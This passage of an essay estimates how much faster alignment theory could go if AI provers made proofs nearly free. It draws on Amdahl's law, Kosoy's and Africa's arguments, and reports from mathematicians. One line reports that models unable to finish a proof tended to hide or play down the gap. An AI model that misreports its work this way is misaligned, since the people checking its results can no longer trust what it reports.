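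There are some remedies for correlation. If theorists kept their results in a single Lean library, a program could list every theorem that depends on a particular definition or stated assumption, though it couldn't find assumptions that nobody wrote down. Bowkis and colleagues think it could help to draw networks that show how pieces of evidence depend on each other, as safety engineers already do. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and scoring those papers by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them alone. A strong theorem could also simplify the assessment by replacing many separate experiments, but its assumptions would need their own evidence.

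### Research that people can only think about

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people can test claims by experiment and have a good record of recognizing progress. In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, and people have to rely on "just thinking about it". Philosophy and futurism are the standard examples, and people have a much weaker record of recognizing progress in them.

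This distinction depends on how people can check a result, however much original thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith wouldn't count it as conceptual research, because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Theoretical alignment research involves both proofs and conceptual questions, sometimes within one paper. Anyone can check the proof that logical induction has ten desirable properties, but whether the criterion captures good reasoning under limited computing power is partly a conceptual question. Each time a theorist derives an expected property from a definition, or finds an example like the coin and the arm, others can check part of such a question.

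In *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating the research that experiments and formal methods can evaluate, and hopes that this will help automate the rest. It might help through better tools, or because AI systems trained on checkable tasks are also good at the others. Bowkis and colleagues argue that relying on this transfer of skill is difficult because nobody can measure it directly without being able to judge the harder tasks.

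Definitions are one thing people still have to check. If an AI system reports that a definition of scheming misses some kind of deception, people can look at the example it gives and decide whether they agree. But a report that the definition misses nothing comes with no such example, so people would need some other reason to believe it.

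## How much faster would alignment theory go if proofs were nearly free?

Some proofs already cost very little. In May 2026, AI systems solved seven of ten new research problems from the First Proof challenge to a publishable standard, for $10 to $1,000 of computing each, according to Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026). How much this could speed up alignment theory depends first on the share of time theorists spend on proofs.

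Suppose proving takes up a share p of the work, and AI makes it s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The work as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

```text
1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)
```

Amdahl's law, from computer science, gives the overall speedup when one part of a process runs faster. If proofs took a hundredth of the time they take now, a theorist who spends 20% of their time on proofs would work about 1.25 times as fast overall. The factor would be about 2.5 for a theorist who spends 60% and about 9 for one who spends 90%. If proofs were instant, the factor for 90% would rise to 10 and the other two would barely change. These shares are only illustrations, because nobody seems to have measured how alignment theorists divide their time.

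The speedup also depends on how much of the proving the prover can do. If it can do four-fifths and people have to do the rest at their old speed, the theorist who spends 60% of the time on proofs works only about 1.9 times as fast.

### Fewer wasted definitions

Vanessa Kosoy argued for a larger gain in 2024, after AlphaProof's olympiad result. Kosoy accepted that much of agent foundations is a search for the right formalizations, but called proofs a critical part of that search. Theorists propose a definition, try to prove what should follow from it, and return to the definition when they fail. Someone who can't tell whether the expected theorem is true may spend months on a definition that doesn't work. A fast prover could therefore shorten the search for definitions as well as the time spent on proofs.

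For example, suppose a project tries ten definitions and only the last succeeds. Each takes ten weeks, six on proofs and four on everything else, so the project takes 100 weeks. If proofs become 100 times faster, it takes about 41 weeks, which is the factor of 2.5 again. Now suppose the prover also refutes five of the definitions so early that the theorist spends one week on non-proof work for each instead of four. The project then takes about 26 weeks, a factor of 3.9.

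The difference matters even more to a theorist who does little proving. If proofs take two of the ten weeks, eliminating that time speeds up the project by a factor of 1.25. If early refutations again save three-quarters of the other work on five definitions, the factor rises to 2.

Theorists could also test many definitions at once. An AI system might write twenty versions of a definition, and a prover might check overnight whether each one has the properties it should. If exactly one is right, a theorist checking them one at a time in random order would go through nine or ten wrong ones first, on average.

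AI's record in mathematics suggests that it would be good at refuting claims. Timothy Gowers observed in August 2026 that several of its most famous results are counterexamples, although The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* also quotes him saying that language models can "find proofs of difficult statements as well". One counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one polynomial map can undo another. *Mathematics and AI* (Goldberg, 2026) notes that the conjecture had stood since 1884, and that anyone can check the counterexample, which is only a few lines long.

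But Goldberg, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Oxford, also says that the counterexample "doesn't really teach us anything". A bare counterexample to a definition is useful to an alignment theorist because it shows that the definition should be abandoned, but it may give them no better idea of what to try next. And the prover can refute a definition only if somebody has stated which properties should follow from it. Researchers who work on logical counterfactuals mostly lack the long list of such properties that researchers on logical uncertainty had, so they would save fewer rounds.

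One person replied to Kosoy that proofs would be worth speeding up only until proof search was saturated and the bottlenecks were entirely elsewhere. The formula also implies that once a proof takes a few hours instead of six weeks, getting it in a few minutes saves almost no additional time.

### The "second chance" argument

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, written by an undergraduate in late December 2024, argued that theorists should prepare for this change immediately. People in AI safety tended to think that theory was promising only if very capable AI was a long way off, but the paper argued that AI's abilities would improve at different rates. Because Lean provides such a clean reward, developers could train provers very hard, and provers would probably become excellent while AI was still fairly bad at planning long projects. During that period, a theorist could consult the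 equivalent of a brilliant PhD student at any time, and the scarce skill would be asking the right questions.

The student thought theorists had two to three months to prepare. He or she recommended that they agree on definitions and write them in Lean, but not spend time formalizing proofs of known theorems. The student also thought each researcher should write 100 to 1,000 questions in advance, so that when a much better prover came out, nobody would lose a week or two deciding what to ask. The student's last recommendation was to insist on proofs in Lean, because models that couldn't finish a proof tended to hide or play down the gap.

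The estimate of two to three months was far too short. AI solved its first famous open problem in May 2026, seventeen months after the post, and OpenAI's ten advances came three months later with Lean certificates. A commenter who could easily imagine the period lasting several years has been closer so far.

The student correctly predicted the order in which these abilities would arrive. By the summer of 2026, the mathematician Abhishek Saha considered the best models "at least as good as a solid and indefatigable PhD student" in his area, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. In the same year, the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly on open-ended research projects. The gap is less clear for long projects with a definite goal, such as the six weeks Alpöge and Claude spent on the Riemann hypothesis.

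The student didn't foresee that AI would also do much of the preparation. Claude wrote the first problems in Levine's collection and the Lean statements for the trust project. People still have to decide which questions matter and whether the Lean statements match what they meant. A bank of questions would therefore be valuable mainly for the thought that went into choosing them. Having it ready for a new release would save a week or two, which would matter little in a period that has already lasted much longer.

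### When proving was never the main cost

Many proofs in agent foundations are short. The theorems about an agent that influences its shutdown button take a few lines of algebra, and the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem has five steps. People had known what was wrong with the standard account of logical uncertainty for over sixty years before anyone thought of limiting the bookmaker. If proofs take 5% of the time in this kind of work, eliminating that time would speed it up by about 5%.

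*Logical Induction* is an exception, since it has long appendices of proofs. Theorists who study debate or circuits probably also spend more of their time on proofs, because their definitions are more settled. A single estimate of the speedup for all of alignment theory would therefore be misleading.

The alignment researcher David Demitri Africa looked at the whole field and came to a similar conclusion. Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts the work into four categories:

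- **Specified technical work**, such as proving a lemma when the strategy is clear. In March 2026 Africa expected AI to do nearly all of this within 6 to 12 months.
- **Open-ended technical work**, such as finding a new proof strategy, or proving a new property of a debate protocol under different assumptions.
- **Formalization**, such as defining deceptive alignment precisely enough that researchers can be confident a test measures it.
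- **Strategic judgement**, such as deciding which research directions are worth pursuing. Africa suspects that AI will take this over last.

Africa thinks most of the research agendas under discussion are stuck on formalization. Three of the five say explicitly that the right precise questions haven't been found. An AI system can suggest twenty formalizations, but a person has to recognize which one captures the concern. Africa guesses that this kind of help might make formalization about twice as fast, with no sudden improvement within 18 months.

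Even doubling the speed of formalization helps a lot if formalization takes up enough of the work. Suppose a theorist spends 20% of their time on proofs, 40% on formalization and 40% on judgement. Making proofs 100 times faster cuts the total time by about a fifth, and so does making formalization twice as fast. Together they make the theorist about 1.7 times as fast, and after that only faster formalization or judgement can help much.

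Part of Africa's forecast is already out of date. Africa expected mathematical work to lag behind experimental machine learning by perhaps 6 to 12 months, partly because the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath was 37.5%. By September, AI had solved nearly all of a corrected version of that tier. But that result concerns technical work. Africa's forecast about formalization runs until September 2027, and FrontierMath scores can't test it. Africa called the quantitative evidence for that forecast "thin" and asked readers to suggest a good benchmark.

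The note also describes what would prove the forecast wrong. Someone might build tools that quickly derive experimental predictions from a formalization, so that researchers could test it in days. Or taste might turn out to be ordinary reasoning plus a large search. A machine might then find a good definition by trying many possibilities, even though people experience the choice as an intuitive leap.

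*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, objects more broadly to plans for automated alignment research. It argues that progress depends mainly on institutional capacity, which takes time to build, and that structural barriers would hold the research back even if the AI systems were clever enough. Some forecasters, by contrast, assume that better AI will automatically produce more alignment research, so that most of the work could happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

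The objection covers experiments as well as theory, but it clearly applies to provers. The strongest ones have often been available only inside the companies that made them. A small field also has few people who can read the results, and training more takes longer than a few months. Resolution's large grant should help with hiring and access to models. If the position paper is right, such investments have to come well before the provers are at their best.

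### What mathematicians report

Mathematicians have used these models more than alignment theorists have, and some have described how the models affected their work. In *Large Language Models in Math* (2026), Aaron Pixton of the University of Michigan writes that he doesn't think AI speeds up his research by more than about 15%. Models are good at writing code and finding papers, but he never spent much time on those. He is limited mainly by his own understanding, which depends largely on how long he has thought about a subject.

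Kosoy's loop most resembles what Pixton calls sanity checking. Pixton describes a statement he is unsure about to a model, takes a break, and comes back to see whether it has found a counterexample or a standard proof. He finds the models good at this, but the benefit is fairly small because he checks such things himself as he goes. Often, writing the question down makes everything clear and he doesn't need the model. He also finds that models have trouble with problems of the form "find a nice description of" some object, which are closer to the search for definitions than "prove or disprove" problems are.

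Lean could save Pixton some time. When he asked a model to prove a statement he cared about, it produced four steps. The first contained a useful observation, but the other three relied on plausible lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days on them before finding a better argument himself. A year earlier, Pixton (2025) had written that models are much more useful when you can easily verify their output. If the model had been required to write its proof in Lean, he would have learned about the gaps at once.

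Other mathematicians describe much larger gains on particular tasks. The Decoder reports that Saha spent one day with GPT-5.5 Pro on routine work that would previously have taken weeks, and now feels more like a conductor than "the whole orchestra". In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, Gowers says GPT 5.6 Pro solved two problems he had thought hard about, both on the first attempt. He also used an AI system called Aristotle to write a complicated paper in Lean without knowing any Lean. Goldberg says a single prompt can now solve some problems she had tried and failed to solve, though she prefers not to work that way.

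These reports suggest that s can be very large. They give little evidence about p, because none of the three estimates how much of a working year the change affects. Baker (2026) writes in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* that solving hard problems is only a small part of what mathematicians do, and lists finding good definitions among the other parts. He has used AI to prove and formalize new theorems, so his view is informed by experience with it.

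They also disagree about whether people will keep doing the rest of the work. Baker expects AI to be as creative as the best living mathematicians fairly soon, and probably more creative. Gowers expects it to eventually overtake people at building theories and formulating definitions, perhaps within two or three years, perhaps much later. Goldberg doubts that AI will ever produce the key ideas. If Baker or Gowers is right, formalization will take less time too, and an estimate of the speedup based only on faster proofs will be far too low.

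For now, easily generated proofs seem to create work as well as save it. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao said that before a solution becomes part of mathematics, people have to verify it, communicate it, digest it, accept it, and finally give it a settled place in the subject. Duke Kunshan University reports that Tao called this last and slowest stage the "most valuable part of the entire process". Dozens of AI proofs on a website about Erdős's problems were already waiting for someone to vouch for them.

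According to The Decoder's summary of his argument, Tao also points out that researchers who work slowly through a proof develop expertise, discover new directions and record instructive dead ends. An AI system that goes straight from the hypothesis to the result can skip all of this. An alignment theorist who never struggles with a proof might have to spend time learning in some other way why a definition fails.

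The trust project had this problem on a small scale: weeks of work remained to understand what Claude had proved. Suppose that checking statements and digesting results increases the time spent on everything except proving by 50%. The table compares this case with the earlier estimates, showing the speed of the whole project relative to work without AI.

| Share of time on proofs | Proofs 100 times faster | Prover also refutes half the definitions early | Instead, other work grows by half |
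|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 9.2 | 14 | 6.3 |

In the last column, the theorist who spends 20% of their time on proofs ends up slower than before. That theorist could avoid the loss by asking for fewer proofs, ideally the ones most likely to rule out a definition. The numbers are also comparable only if the finished work is equally reliable in every case. A project can finish early and still be wrong if errors in its definitions go unnoticed.

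### Do better provers also speed up AI?

Faster progress in alignment theory is worth less if the same provers also bring dangerous AI systems closer. People argued about this in the replies to Kosoy, who saw provers as a relatively safe way to use AI's growing abilities for alignment. Kosoy didn't expect the theorems themselves to speed up AI much, because developers weren't making progress mainly by discovering theorems. If that changed, Kosoy would consider it great news, because it would mean that people finally understood something about what they were building.

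Another participant was more worried about the methods than the theorems. Techniques that improve a prover could also improve reasoning in general models and bring powerful AI sooner. One answer was that the methods depend on proofs a computer can check, and most other subjects have no comparable source of training data. The critic replied that models above a certain level of ability could judge each other's reasoning steps in other subjects, though much less exactly than Lean checks a proof. Someone else thought skills in mathematics and programming already transferred somewhat to other tasks.

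They also disagreed about whether anyone could keep the methods private. A responsible group could withhold its code and offer its prover only to selected people. But research on provers might need so much computing power that it would be hard to do outside a large company, and ideas would probably spread within one. From the start, Kosoy's claim covered only a hypothetical project that built provers for agent foundations, leaked nothing dangerous and never used the work for other purposes. Kosoy did not claim that working on provers at Google DeepMind was good overall.

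That kind of project is now harder to imagine. AlphaProof was a specialized system, but the strongest provers of 2026 are mostly general models that also write software and do other tasks. Companies now have their own reasons to improve these models, and a few paying alignment theorists add very little to the incentive. The worry about transfer remains, and Gowers mentions it as one reason an author might not want AI to learn from mathematical papers. It applies most to anyone who trains a new prover for alignment research, since a method that improved the prover's reasoning would probably be just as useful to a company training a general model.
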